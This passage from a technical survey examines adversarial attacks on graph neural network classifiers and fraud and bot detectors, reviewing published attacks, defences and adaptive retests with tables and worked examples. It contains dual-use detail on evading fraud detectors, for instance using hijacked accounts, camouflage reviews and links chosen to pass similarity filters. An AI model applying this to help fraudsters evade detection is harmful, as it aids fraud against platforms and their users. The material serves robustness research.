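$\bar{A}$ averages over a node's neighbours, excluding the node itself, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the node's own attributes. A plain mean over a node and its $d$ neighbours gives the node's own attributes a weight of $1/(1+d)$. By the theorem, if $\alpha$ exceeds this weight for the node the attacker uses, a harmful link change does strictly less damage than under the plain mean. The marketplace score above corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$, apart from a factor of two. The proof assumes a very regular graph and covers one change at a time. It shows only that the damage is smaller, so the prediction may still change.

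The experiments used Nettack to change only links, with as many changes per target as the target had links. Each of the three rounds used 60 random targets, including those the GCN already misclassified, because leaving them out would have given the GCN an unfair advantage. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly before the attack and after it with retraining. The models listed between the GCN and the graph-free network all have some form of separate channel.

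| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 → 18.3 | 72.8 → 20.6 | 85.0 → 5.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 → 36.7 | 70.6 → 31.7 | 84.4 → 33.3 |
| H2GCN | 82.8 → 38.9 | 69.4 → 27.2 | 87.8 → 44.4 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 → 21.7 | 67.8 → 24.4 | 85.6 → 13.9 |
| APPNP | 72.2 → 58.3 | 68.3 → 56.1 | 86.7 → 79.4 |
| Graph-free network | 64.4 | 70.6 | 86.1 |

GraphSAGE kept more of its accuracy than the GCN on all three graphs, but its accuracy still ended far below that of the graph-free network. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it had no clear lead over that network before the attack, so the links provided almost no benefit for an attacker to cancel.

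Metattack produced similar results. With 20% of Cora's edges changed before training, GraphSAGE scored 54.7% and the GCN 32.0%, while the graph-free network scored 64.6%. If accuracy falls linearly, GraphSAGE drops to the graph-free network's level when about 13% of the edges are changed, and the GCN does so at about 7%. Aslan and colleagues' results put the GCN's threshold at 17% on the same graph, so these estimates vary a lot between studies.

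Part of GraphSAGE's advantage may come from how it was tested. Nettack selected its changes using a simplified GCN, so they may work better against a GCN than against GraphSAGE. When Finkelshtein and colleagues calculated their gradients on the model under attack, GraphSAGE was no safer against changed attributes.

The heterophily study also calculated guarantees that don't depend on a particular attack. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph, takes the majority answer, and calculates how many edits will, with high probability, leave that answer unchanged. On Cora this number averaged 0.13 added links per correctly classified paper for GraphSAGE and 0.06 for the GCN. For most papers, neither model had any guarantee against even one added link.

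### Where the protection ends

Training sets the weight of each channel. If it doubles the neighbours' weight in the marketplace example, the account at +1.5, which was safe before, gets a negative score at the 29th purchase. If it triples the weight, this happens at the 13th. Training tends to favour neighbours because they are often the better evidence on clean data.

The results for APPNP and GPR-GNN fit this explanation. APPNP first makes a prediction from each node's own attributes, then repeatedly averages it with the neighbours' predictions, adding the original back each time with a weight fixed in advance. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. APPNP held up far better under attack, though on Cora it started ten points lower. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

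A separate channel also can't help much when the node's own attributes are uninformative. An account with a value of zero gets its label from its neighbours, and five purchases are enough to change that label. Neighbour context is most useful for these accounts, so an operator can't simply ignore it.

Extreme attributes are the remaining problem. In data that only records whether a word is present, no attribute can reach −10, but amounts, counts and frequencies may have no natural limit. GraphSAGE rescales each representation to length one only after averaging the neighbours' raw attributes. By then an extreme neighbour has already changed the vector's direction, which rescaling preserves. An operator could cap the attributes before averaging. When Finkelshtein and colleagues raised the cap on Pubmed, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell much less than a GAT's.

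An attacker may not even need to know that the model is GraphSAGE. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived the worst attribute change for a GCN without its nonlinear functions:

$$\Delta X^{*} = \sqrt{\gamma}\; \frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^{\top}$$

Here $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squared changes, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $w_1$ is the combination of attributes that the trained weights amplify most. The attack moves every node's attributes along $w_1$, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's number of links, counting the self-link. On two graphs with continuous attributes, the attack transferred to GraphSAGE and three other models with 97–104% efficiency. Because this attacker can change every node, including the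 target, the result is better evidence of how similar the models are than of what one neighbour can do.

### Sampling and unseen nodes

GraphSAGE averages a random sample of neighbours, so it may miss the attacker's node, but sampling doesn't reduce the node's average influence. If a target has 100 neighbours and the model samples ten, the node appears in one prediction out of ten, but then makes up a tenth of the average instead of a hundredth.

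Sampling neighbours can help or hurt the defence, depending on how extreme the attacking neighbour is. Suppose the account at +1.5 has 99 neighbours at +1 and one at −50. Averaging all 100 neighbours gives a score of about 2, so the attack always fails. A random sample of ten includes the extreme neighbour one time in ten, and the attack then succeeds because the score falls to −2.6. If the extreme neighbour is at −300 instead, the full average always gives the wrong answer, while sampling still does so only one time in ten. On citation graphs sampling makes little difference, because papers there have about four links and Hamilton and colleagues sampled up to 25.

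GraphSAGE can also score new nodes without retraining, so an operator can keep using a model trained on a trusted older graph. This again limits the harm from Metattack, whose changes lowered most models' accuracy by less than two percentage points in the heterophily study when made after training. It does not protect against Nettack. On Pubmed, GraphSAGE's accuracy on the targeted nodes was 34.4% when Nettack changed the graph after training and 33.3% when the model trained on the changed graph.

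The same feature makes new accounts useful to an attacker, because each one affects its neighbours' scores as soon as it has a link.

### A bot detector for an online shop

Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, used GraphSAGE to find automated visitors to an online shop. The nodes in their graph are browsing sessions and web pages, and each session is linked to the pages it visited. The data cover about 80,000 real sessions over two weeks. About 5% of the traffic came from bots, some from real attacks and some from scripts the researchers ran.

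GraphSAGE detected bots better than a graph-free network given the same session attributes, such as duration and request rate. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random bot gets a higher score than a random human. GraphSAGE reached 0.971 and the graph-free network 0.910. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, GraphSAGE caught 90% of the bots and the graph-free network 75%.

This gain depended on cleaning the graph first. Almost every session loads the same style files, and with those left in, GraphSAGE's AUC fell to 0.876 even without an attacker. That was below the baseline, although GraphSAGE still caught more bots at the chosen threshold.

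The robustness test added links from bot sessions to popular pages or removed links to unpopular ones. Changing two links per session lowered GraphSAGE's AUC from 0.971 to 0.958, still above the baseline. With more changes, its lead shrank. The baseline also lost accuracy, because an extra page visit changes a session's attributes as well as its links. This makes the comparison more realistic than one that changes only the links.

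But the bots followed a simple rule and didn't search for the most damaging pages. On Cora-ML, Nettack did about three times as much harm as random links to other classes, so a bot operator who searched might do much better than the bots in this test. Zhao and colleagues don't report an attack that changes session attributes directly, such as by browsing more slowly, or one that uses a second session to hide the first.

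The second session is the closest equivalent to Finkelshtein and colleagues' attack. A session's direct neighbours are pages, whose content the shop controls. The other sessions that visited those pages are two hops away, and a bot operator can create as many of them as he likes. On the citation graphs, altering a node two hops away did much less harm than altering a well-chosen neighbour, but the attack altered only one node.

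Sampling gives the operator another way to hide. The detector randomly samples 15 pages per session, so if a bot visits 50 pages and five are suspicious, the sample misses all five about 15% of the time. If the bot adds 50 popular pages to the session, that rises to 44%.

The detector may also not handle the session's own vector separately, because the published formula averages it with its neighbours' vectors, as a GCN does. If the code follows the formula, every extra visit to a popular page also dilutes the evidence from the session's own behaviour.

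Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on the first week and scored new sessions from the second without retraining. GraphSAGE's AUC slipped to 0.963, while the baseline's fell to 0.850. GraphSAGE struggled mostly with sessions that visited pages it had not seen before, because these pages gave it little context. The researchers didn't combine this test with an attack, so it is unclear how well the detector would handle bots that seek out new pages.

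## Fake accounts and fraud gangs that must build their own links

Nettack and Metattack can change links between other people's papers, but an attacker on a social network or review site usually can't change other users' links. The attacker can register accounts, write posts and reviews, and send friend requests, and may also control a few stolen accounts. How much this limits the attacker depends on how much effort or money each link takes, and on whether a real account could have the attributes the attack requires.

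### Why fake accounts should have few genuine friends

Many detectors of fake accounts use only the links. They start from some accounts known to be fake and some known to be genuine, and spread these labels along friendships. This is a form of collective classification, and companies have used it to find malware and fraudulent users, according to Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*. They studied a version called linearised loopy belief propagation, or LinLBP, which computes a score for every account $u$:

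$$p_u = q_u + w \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} p_v$$

The starting score $q_u$ is $\theta$ for an account labelled fake, $-\theta$ for one labelled genuine and 0 for all others. The weight $w$ is the same for every link and never exceeds 0.5. The detector repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and classifies an account as genuine if its final score is negative.

Suppose an unlabelled account has four fake friends at +0.5 each, and $w$ is 0.01. Its score is 0.02. Each genuine friend at −0.5 subtracts 0.005, so the fifth one makes the score negative. The marketplace example uses the same rule.

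To defend against this, the method relies on such friendships being scarce. An attacker can link his fake accounts to each other as often as he likes, but a friendship with a genuine user requires that person's consent. If he can get only fifty of these friendships and each fake account needs five to stay hidden, he can hide only ten accounts, even if he registers a thousand more. TrustRank relied on a similar assumption to defend against link farms.

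Real data from Twitter cast doubt on the assumption. Wang and Gong used a graph of 21 million users and 265 million links, each joining two users who follow each other. They treated 145,183 users as fraudulent because Twitter had suspended them. About 18 million links joined fraudulent users to normal ones. These were only 7% of all links, but they averaged roughly 124 per suspended account, while the average user had 25 links in total.

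These links were clearly not scarce, though the figure needs some caution. A suspended account isn't necessarily fake, and a few accounts with thousands of followers can raise the average. Following someone back also takes less trust than accepting a friend request, so a network of real friendships might look different.

Wang and Gong note that collective classification becomes less accurate as such links increase, even without an attack. LinLBP still missed none of the fraudulent Twitter accounts they chose as targets. But a detector that flagged every account would also miss none, and they don't report how many normal Twitter users LinLBP wrongly flagged.

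### An attack with a price for every link

Most of the attacks on citation graphs counted every change equally. Wang and Gong gave each pair of accounts $u$ and $v$ a price $C_{uv}$ for adding or deleting the link between them. The attacker controls a set of fraudulent accounts and looks for the cheapest changes that make all of them pass as genuine:

$$\min_{B} \sum_{u<v} B_{uv}\, C_{uv}$$

Here $B_{uv}$ is 1 if the attacker changes the link between $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise, and the attacker can change at most $K$ links for any account.

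With 21 million users, there are far too many pairs to search, so Wang and Gong considered only pairs that include a target and let $B_{uv}$ take fractional values. Instead of requiring every target to pass, they added a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the targets' scores. The algorithm alternates between updating the scores and improving the choice of links.

In this version a new link from a target to account $v$ is worth its price if $v$ has a negative score and

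$$\lambda\, w\, |p_v| > C_{uv}.$$

The attacker therefore looks for friends who are cheap to acquire and whom the detector considers very likely to be genuine.

Wang and Gong tried three sets of costs. In the first, every change costs 1, and in the second, costs vary at random between 1 and 10. In the third, which is the most realistic, a link between two fraudulent accounts costs 1, a link to one of 100 hijacked genuine accounts costs 10, and a link to any other genuine account costs 100. These numbers are invented, and Wang and Gong stress that they may have no meaning beyond making some links cost more than others.

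The table shows the percentage of 100 target Twitter accounts that LinLBP missed, with at most 20 changes per target. "Delete and add" is a simple strategy that drops links to other fraudulent accounts, then adds links to random normal ones.

| How the attacker chose the targets | No attack | Random changes | Delete and add | Planned, equal prices | Planned, prices of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
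| At random | 0 | 2 | 40 | 85 | 82 |
| A connected group | 0 | 2 | 43 | 88 | 85 |
| Close to normal users | 0 | 1 | 52 | 87 | 83 |

Making links to strangers cost a hundred times more hardly protected the detector, apparently because the attacker used few of them. For the targets chosen at random, the attacker made 1,855 changes at a total cost of 26,550, or about 14 each. At these costs, at most 249 of the changes, or about two and a half per target, can have involved a genuine account that the attacker had not hijacked. Nearly all the rest involved hijacked accounts or the attacker's own.

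So an attacker who holds enough stolen accounts needs the consent of very few strangers. The main limit is then the supply of stolen accounts, and the attacker in this test had one for every account he wanted to hide. The results don't show how well the attack would work with only five stolen accounts.

Three smaller graphs, from Facebook, Enron's email records and the review site Epinions, contained no known fraudsters, so Wang and Gong copied each graph, labelled the copy fraudulent, and added 10,000 random links between the original and the copy. The attack was least effective on Facebook, where users average 44 links, so 20 changes matter less. With the third set of prices, LinLBP missed 60% to 69% of the targets on Facebook.

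The same changes also fooled detectors the attacker hadn't designed them for. The table compares these changes with Nettack's on the Facebook graph, for a connected group of targets. The random-walk detector spreads labels much as LinLBP does, and LINE learns a representation of each account from its links. Figures are the percentage of targets each detector missed.

| Detector | No attack | Wang and Gong, equal prices | Wang and Gong, prices of 1, 10 and 100 | Nettack, equal prices |
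|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0 | 94 | 68 | 22 |
| Random walk | 3 | 92 | 63 | 33 |
| LINE | 1 | 85 | 62 | 58 |
| GCN | 5 | 54 | 45 | 64 |

Wang and Gong suggest that the GCN resists their attack because it uses the graph in a more sophisticated way. Nettack's results suggest a simpler explanation, that each attack works best on the kind of model it was planned against. Wang and Gong tested the GCN only on Facebook and Enron, so they have no result for it on the Twitter graph, which contains real fraudsters.

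The attack also made LinLBP wrongly flag more genuine accounts. The share rose from 1% to between 9% and 11% on Facebook, and from 0% to 10% on Epinions. Suspicion probably spreads to genuine accounts along the new links, just as trust spreads to the fakes. A platform could hardly keep using a detector that flagged a tenth of its genuine users as fake, although Wang and Gong call the increase slight.

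The attacker doesn't need to see the whole network. On Epinions, knowing 20% of the genuine accounts and the links between them worked almost as well as knowing them all, and a web crawler could collect that much from many sites. The changes do leave a trace, because a user's friends often know each other but the friends an attacker adds usually don't. For the connected group on Facebook, the share of a target's friends who are linked to each other fell from 0.54 to 0.49, a difference too small to identify a fake account on its own.

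LinLBP uses no attributes, so a graph-free baseline would have no input and the break-even budget can't be calculated. An operator using LinLBP can't respond to an attack by ignoring the links unless they have other data about the accounts.

### Designing a new account

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, gave up stolen accounts as well. Their attacker can only register new nodes, and every existing node, attribute and link stays as it was. If $A$ is the original adjacency matrix and $X$ the original attributes, the altered graph is

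$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & E \\ E^{\top} & O \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{in}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker chooses $E$, the links between existing and new nodes, $O$, the links among the new nodes, and $X_{\text{in}}$, the new nodes' attributes. The attack is called AFGSM and builds the new nodes one at a time:

1. Train the same simplified two-layer GCN that Nettack uses, on the original graph. This gives a weight matrix $W$.
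2. Divide the budget of links among the new nodes at random.
3. List every word that counts more towards the chosen wrong class than towards the target's true class, which means comparing two columns of $W$. Give the new node a random selection from this list, with as many words as an average paper has.
4. Calculate how much a link from the new node to each existing node would help, and create the best ones.
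5. Add the node to the graph and repeat.

Wang and colleagues assume that adding one node barely changes how many links its neighbours have. The target's score then depends linearly on the new node's words and links, so the attacker can calculate the best choice without searching. The assumption is poor for a target with only one or two links, but it makes the attack very fast. On a citation graph with over 10,000 papers, Metattack took about 3,000 times as long.

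Most of the damage comes from linking the new node to the target. The attacker can use the remaining links to connect the new node to a paper on the wrong topic, which brings that paper's words within two steps of the target, as far as the GCN reaches. Linking the new node to one of the target's existing neighbours can also help, by giving the new node's own words a second route to the target. In both cases, nodes with few links are the most useful.

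If a target has three neighbours with three links each, an attacker can add a new node with two links, one to the target and one to an unrelated paper. In the simplified GCN, the new node's words then have a weight of 0.14 in the target's score, compared with 0.10 for the words of each real neighbour. With ten such nodes, the new words have a combined weight of 0.62, compared with 0.13 for the words of the three real neighbours together.

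For each graph, Wang and colleagues chose 50 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly. They added ten new nodes and twenty new links for each target, then retrained the GCN on the altered graph, in which the new nodes had no labels. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN still classified correctly. The last column gives the results when the attacker retrains the surrogate after adding each node.

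| Graph | No attack | Random new nodes | AFGSM | AFGSM with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 89 | 77 | 22 | 10 |
| Cora | 93 | 87 | 30 | 21 |
| DBLP | 88 | 71 | 25 | 22 |
| Pubmed | 90 | 85 | 16 | 14 |

Wang and colleagues also adapted Nettack so that it could only add nodes. With the same budget, it left the GCN with 32% accuracy on the Cora targets. When Nettack could edit the target's own words and links, accuracy was 1% on Cora-ML. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the objection about access is partly right, since an attacker who can't change existing nodes does less damage, though still a lot.

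The attacker had a generous budget, though. A paper in Cora has about four links, so the attacker gave it more than twice as many fake neighbours as real ones. On the discussion site Reddit, where posts have about 70 links on average, the attacker added half as many new nodes as the target had links and didn't choose their attributes. Accuracy fell from 86% to 57%, while adding the same number of random nodes had no effect.

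Wang and colleagues didn't test a graph-free network, which this attack wouldn't affect. Aslan and colleagues' graph-free network, which also learned from 10% of the labels, scored 62% to 64% on Cora. AFGSM reduces the GCN's score to half of that or less. A graph-free network would probably have done even better on the 50 target papers than on Cora as a whole, because the surrogate had classified all 50 correctly.

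Wang and colleagues mention that some Facebook users set their accounts to block friend requests from people with whom they share no friends. To represent such users, they tested a version of the attack in which the new nodes could link to other nodes but not to the target. The attack still worked, but much less well. This result is consistent with those of Nettack's influencer attack and the single-node attacks from two hops away.

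### Attributes that no text would produce

In the citation graphs, an attacker can give a new paper almost any set of words. Apart from limiting the number of words, Wang and colleagues require only that every pair of words in a new paper already appear together in some existing paper. This rules out absurd pairs, but every pair among thirty words can meet the requirement even if no existing paper contains all thirty.

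On a review site, the attacker submits a text and the site computes the attributes from it, so he can't set them directly. He would need to find a text that produces the attributes he wants and still reads like a review. If the attributes record which words occur, he can include the words he wants, but the text will contain other words too. If a language model computes the attributes, there may be no text that produces the exact numbers he wants. Wang and colleagues attacked only the links in the Reddit data because its attributes had already been processed in this way.

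An attacker's easiest option is to copy a genuine text from the class he wants to imitate. This guarantees a realistic set of attributes, but not the most damaging one. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a version of AFGSM that gave new nodes attributes sampled from the original graph and let the attacker choose only their links. It was significantly weaker than full AFGSM but still lowered the GCN's accuracy. With Nettack, changing words had added little to changing links. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Nettack's being able to edit an existing paper's words only slightly, whereas a new node has no earlier words to preserve.

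Fake nodes with no attributes can also disrupt a model if it accepts unrealistic links. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) injects nodes whose attributes are all zero. The attacker needs no surrogate model and sees the target model's outputs only once. They link the new nodes to existing ones with fractional weights, such as 0.03, and use the outputs to give more weight to links that are likely to disturb the model more. The new nodes still affect predictions because they act as bridges. In a two-layer model, each one collects the attributes of the nodes linked to it and passes the mixture back to them.

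Adding 135 nodes to Cora, equal to 5% of its papers, cut the GCN's accuracy from 87% to 48%. GraphSAGE lost only three points. It divides the sum over a node's neighbours by the total link weight, so an empty node with a tiny weight barely changes the average. When the new nodes instead had random values spread over all the words, GraphSAGE lost 55 points, and it lost 52 when the link weights were random too.

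Random weights did nearly as much harm as planned ones, so most of this damage comes from the strange inputs rather than the planning. Two people on a social network are either friends or not, so a model could reject fractional links, which would block this version of the attack. Kohli and Sikdar say that filtering the input can prevent the worst effects. Their result is more a warning about careless software than evidence of what a fraudster with a web browser could do. The attack matters more for traffic forecasting and similar tasks, where links normally have weights.

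### Camouflage in reviews

Fraudsters can exploit neighbour context without an optimisation algorithm. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) draws on earlier studies of fraud on real platforms to describe two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, fraudsters change their own attributes, for instance by inserting special characters into a fake review or having a language model write it. In relation camouflage, they connect to honest users or post ordinary reviews among the fake ones. Some paid reviewers probe a site to find out which links its detector uses.

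This is better evidence of what fraudsters do than any of the simulated attacks, but it doesn't show how much those actions reduce detectors' accuracy.

The graphs in this work have several kinds of link, called relations. For example, two reviews may be linked because the same user wrote them, and two accounts because they share an internet address. A fraudster may have mostly honest neighbours under one relation and mostly accomplices under another, so Dou and colleagues' detector, CARE-GNN, selects neighbours separately for each relation.

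First, a small neural network estimates how fraudulent each node looks from that node's own data. The distance between a node $v$ and its neighbour $v'$ is the difference between their estimates:

$$\mathcal{D}(v, v') = \big|\, \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_v)) - \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_{v'})) \,\big|$$

$\mathrm{MLP}$ is the small network, $\sigma$ maps its output to the range from −1 to 1, and $h_v$ is the node's current representation, which at the first layer is just its attributes. The network learns from reviews or accounts that experts have labelled. Dou and colleagues used labels rather than comparing attributes alone because a well-camouflaged fake review can look the same as a genuine one, even to a human reader.

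CARE-GNN then ranks the neighbours under each relation by distance and keeps the closest ones. After each pass through the training data, it raises or lowers the share it keeps, $p$, by a small fixed step, depending on whether the average distance to the neighbours has fallen. Finally, it aggregates the remaining neighbours within each relation and combines the relations, weighting each by its learned share.

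In the marketplace example, the account at +0.2 with four accomplices at +1 passed as honest after five purchases from sellers at −1. Suppose the model now keeps only the closest half of the neighbours. The accomplices are closer to the account than the honest sellers, so they all stay. After twelve purchases, the model keeps the four accomplices and four sellers, and the mean is just positive. After fourteen, it keeps a fifth seller, and the mean falls to −0.08. The filter nearly triples the number of purchases the fraudster needs, but the weakness remains because the filter keeps a fixed share of the neighbours, however many are false.

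The filter can even make detection worse when a fraudster uses both kinds of camouflage. Suppose he rewrites his own attributes until they score −1 and buys from two honest sellers. A plain mean over his account, the four accomplices and the two sellers is still positive, at 0.14, so the model flags him. With the filter, the honest sellers count as his most similar neighbours, so it keeps both of them and only one accomplice. The mean falls to −0.5, and the model no longer flags him. The accomplices' scores had protected the prediction against the change in his attributes, but the filter discarded three of the four.

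Dou and colleagues report that CARE-GNN outperformed other graph neural networks and fraud detectors on two real fraud datasets. The fraudsters in those data had acted before CARE-GNN existed, so the test, like TrustRank's, doesn't show how well the method withstands people who adapt to it.

### Fraud gangs

Fraudsters in a gang can coordinate their camouflage. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) cites recent observations that fraudsters increasingly work in groups. People who commit insurance fraud may collude with doctors or agents to get false diagnoses, and a single spammer may post reviews under many names. Choi and colleagues simulated such gangs in data on spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. They believe theirs is the first study of attacks on graph neural networks built specifically to detect fraud.

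MonTi is an evasion attack in which a gang adds new nodes to maximise the number of its existing members that the detector classifies as honest. The gang can add at most $\Delta$ nodes and $\eta$ links. It knows the original graph and some of the labels and can train a surrogate model, but it has no access to the detector.

Earlier injection methods, including AFGSM, build new nodes one after another, while MonTi generates all their attributes and links in one step. It first picks promising existing nodes from the gang's surroundings. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then processes the gang members, these candidates and the blank new nodes together to produce the attributes and links. Numerical attributes must stay within the range found in the original data.

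The marketplace example shows why a gang might gain from planning jointly. Suppose four members at +0.2 each need five honest-looking neighbours. They need twenty new accounts if each account links to only one member, but five if each account links to all four. Sharing saves the gang fifteen registrations and the time needed to make those accounts look established.

The drawback of sharing is that an account that deals only with fraudsters starts to look like one. A new account at −1 averages −0.4 when linked to one member but −0.04 when linked to all four, so in a two-layer model it would then pass on almost no evidence of honesty. The best number of links for an account therefore depends on its attributes and on what the other new accounts do. MonTi can give one account many links and another only a few, while the earlier methods fix the number in advance.

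Wang and Gong's results provide separate evidence that groups are easier to hide. On the Facebook graph, when all link changes were treated as equally hard, LinLBP missed 94% of the targets if they formed a connected group and 78% if the attacker picked them at random. If one member passes as genuine, its score helps to hide the others. On the Twitter graph, which contains real fraudsters, the difference was only three percentage points, so the advantage may be small in practice.

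Choi and colleagues report that MonTi outperformed existing injection attacks on five real-world graphs. The frauds in these graphs are real, but the researchers partly reconstructed the gangs, grouping fraudulent nodes by shared metadata or links. The new accounts and their links were simulated.

The attack also assumes more freedom than a gang would have. It treats all links as the same kind and lets the gang create them one at a time. In the graphs that Dou and colleagues describe, a link often means that two accounts share something. A new account that uses the gang's internet address is automatically linked to everything else at that address. To be linked to an honest user in the same way, the account would have to use that user's address.

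## Retests of defences that discount suspicious neighbours

Most defences against false links try to recognise misleading neighbours and reduce their influence, as CARE-GNN does for camouflaged fraudsters. These defences need a property that separates false links from genuine ones. That property determines which genuine neighbours the model wrongly discounts and what an attacker has to imitate.

### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

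Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, based a defence on the tendency of attacks to link nodes with dissimilar attributes. Now known as GCN-Jaccard, it compares the two ends of every link before training and removes the link if they are very dissimilar. When the attributes record which words a paper contains, the similarity of papers $u$ and $v$ is

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}.$$

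$M_{11}$ counts the words that appear in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that appear in only one of them.

Suppose two linked papers have 19 words each, the average for Cora, and share four of them. Their similarity is 4/(15 + 15 + 4), or about 0.12. A false neighbour with no words in common scores 0, so a threshold of 0.02 removes that link and keeps the genuine one. In a real attack on a Cora-ML paper that had three links, Nettack removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

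An attacker who knows about the filter can choose a false neighbour that shares one word with the target. Its similarity is 1/37, about 0.027, so the filter keeps the link. An attacker who can also edit the neighbour can copy four of the target's words into a paper that shared none, raising the similarity to 4/38, about 0.105, almost as high as the genuine neighbour's. The filter also cannot restore the link that Nettack removed.

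Wu and colleagues report that the filter stopped targeted attacks without lowering the GCN's accuracy. This is plausible for citation graphs, where genuine neighbours usually share some vocabulary. In graphs where useful neighbours look different from each other, the filter discards information the model needs.

### Down-weighting neighbours and learning a cleaner graph

GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the model, at every layer, and also gives the remaining links different weights. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in GNNGuard's published code, which measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two nodes' representations and drops links that score below 0.1. If two papers have 19 words each, their cosine at the first layer is the number of shared words divided by 19, so two shared words are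 enough to keep a link.

The code then divides each similarity by the total over the node's neighbours and takes the exponential. If a genuine neighbour has four words in common with the target and a false one has two, their normalised similarities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the exponentials are 1.95 and 1.40. The genuine neighbour counts only 1.4 times as much as the false one before the usual GCN scaling, so a false neighbour that passes the threshold keeps most of its influence.

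Wu and colleagues also tried letting the model learn the weights of the links. After a Nettack attack, a GCN misclassified one Cora-ML paper with 99.8% confidence. With trainable link weights, it classified the paper correctly with 91.2% confidence. One paper is very little evidence, but Pro-GNN develops the idea into a full defence. It learns a new matrix of link weights $S$ together with the GCN's own weights $\theta$:

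$$\min_{\theta,\,S}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, S) + \beta_1 \lVert S - A \rVert_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \left\lVert \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert^2 + \beta_3 \lVert S \rVert_* + \beta_4 \lVert S \rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is the attribute vector of node $i$, $d_i$ is its total link weight, and the $\beta$s set the importance of each term. The $\beta_1$ term keeps the new graph close to the original, the $\beta_2$ term penalises links between dissimilar nodes, and the $\beta_4$ term favours graphs with few links. $\lVert S \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $S$, which is small when a few broad patterns, such as communities, account for most of the links. Neither false links between communities nor genuine links between fields fit these patterns.

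SVD-GCN uses only this last idea. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its strongest patterns, then trains an ordinary GCN on the result.

### Replacing the average with a median

A robust aggregation method keeps all the links but combines the neighbours so that a few unusual values can't dominate. The median is the simplest such method. In the marketplace example, the account at +0.2 has four accomplices at +1. If the fraudster adds one neighbour at −10, the mean falls to −0.97, but the median stays at +1. The median therefore solves the problem of extreme attributes, which GraphSAGE's separate channel could not.

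The median offers no more protection than the plain mean against a larger number of ordinary-looking neighbours. Four honest sellers at −1 leave the median at +0.2, and a fifth lowers it to −0.4. The mean also turns negative at the fifth purchase.

The median can also discard good evidence from a minority of neighbours. If the same account has two accomplices at +5 and four honest partners at −1, the mean is about +0.89 but the median is −1, which gives no sign of the two accomplices an investigator would want to know about.

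Soft-Median-GDC uses a smoother version, which calculates the median of each attribute and gives neighbours less weight the further they are from these medians. It first replaces the original links with connections based on a form of PageRank and keeps the 64 strongest for each node.

### Building an attack for each defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that their developers had almost never tested them with adaptive attacks. The developers usually planned an attack against an undefended GCN, then ran the defended model on the altered graph. This test shows whether the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

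They grouped the defences by method and chose seven before running any experiments, usually picking the most cited in each group. Besides the five already described, they tested RGCN and GRAND. RGCN represents each node as a bell curve instead of a single point and gives less weight to uncertain values. GRAND trains the model to make consistent predictions while randomly blanking out some nodes' attributes.

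The main attack on whole graphs was projected gradient descent (PGD). It gives every possible link change a probability, adjusts all the probabilities together along the gradient, and scales them back to fit the budget. It then draws 100 sets of changes and keeps the most damaging one. Unlike a greedy search, PGD can revise its early choices. For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the same search to Metattack's meta-gradient. For individual targets, they also tried each possible link change near the target one at a time, made the most damaging one, and repeated.

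Both approaches need to know how a change affects the defended model. The table lists the main adjustment for each defence.

| Defence | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Considers only links that survive the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Favours links that survive the approximation |
| RGCN | Uses ordinary gradients, with one setting changed for numerical stability |
| Pro-GNN | Plans against several trained models and leaves out the singular-value term |
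| GNNGuard | Switches off the 0.1 threshold while calculating gradients |
| GRAND | Starts from an attack on Pro-GNN and fixes the random choices in training |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Measures distances to all nodes, so that possible new links also have gradients |

These shortcuts apply only while the attacker is planning. The final test uses the complete defence.

SVD-GCN shows how this works in more detail. Its approximation filters out most of Nettack's false links, and gradients through the approximation are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with a simpler formula. If $\delta A$ is the attacker's change and $\mathrm{LRA}$ is the approximation,

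$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes multiplication of matching entries. $P = \sum_k v_k v_k^{\top}$ is the projection onto the graph's strongest patterns $v_k$, and $P_{jj}$ measures how much of a change to node $j$'s links remains after the approximation. The attacker can then use the budget on links with a high $W_{ij}$. This attack mostly adds links to nodes that already have many.

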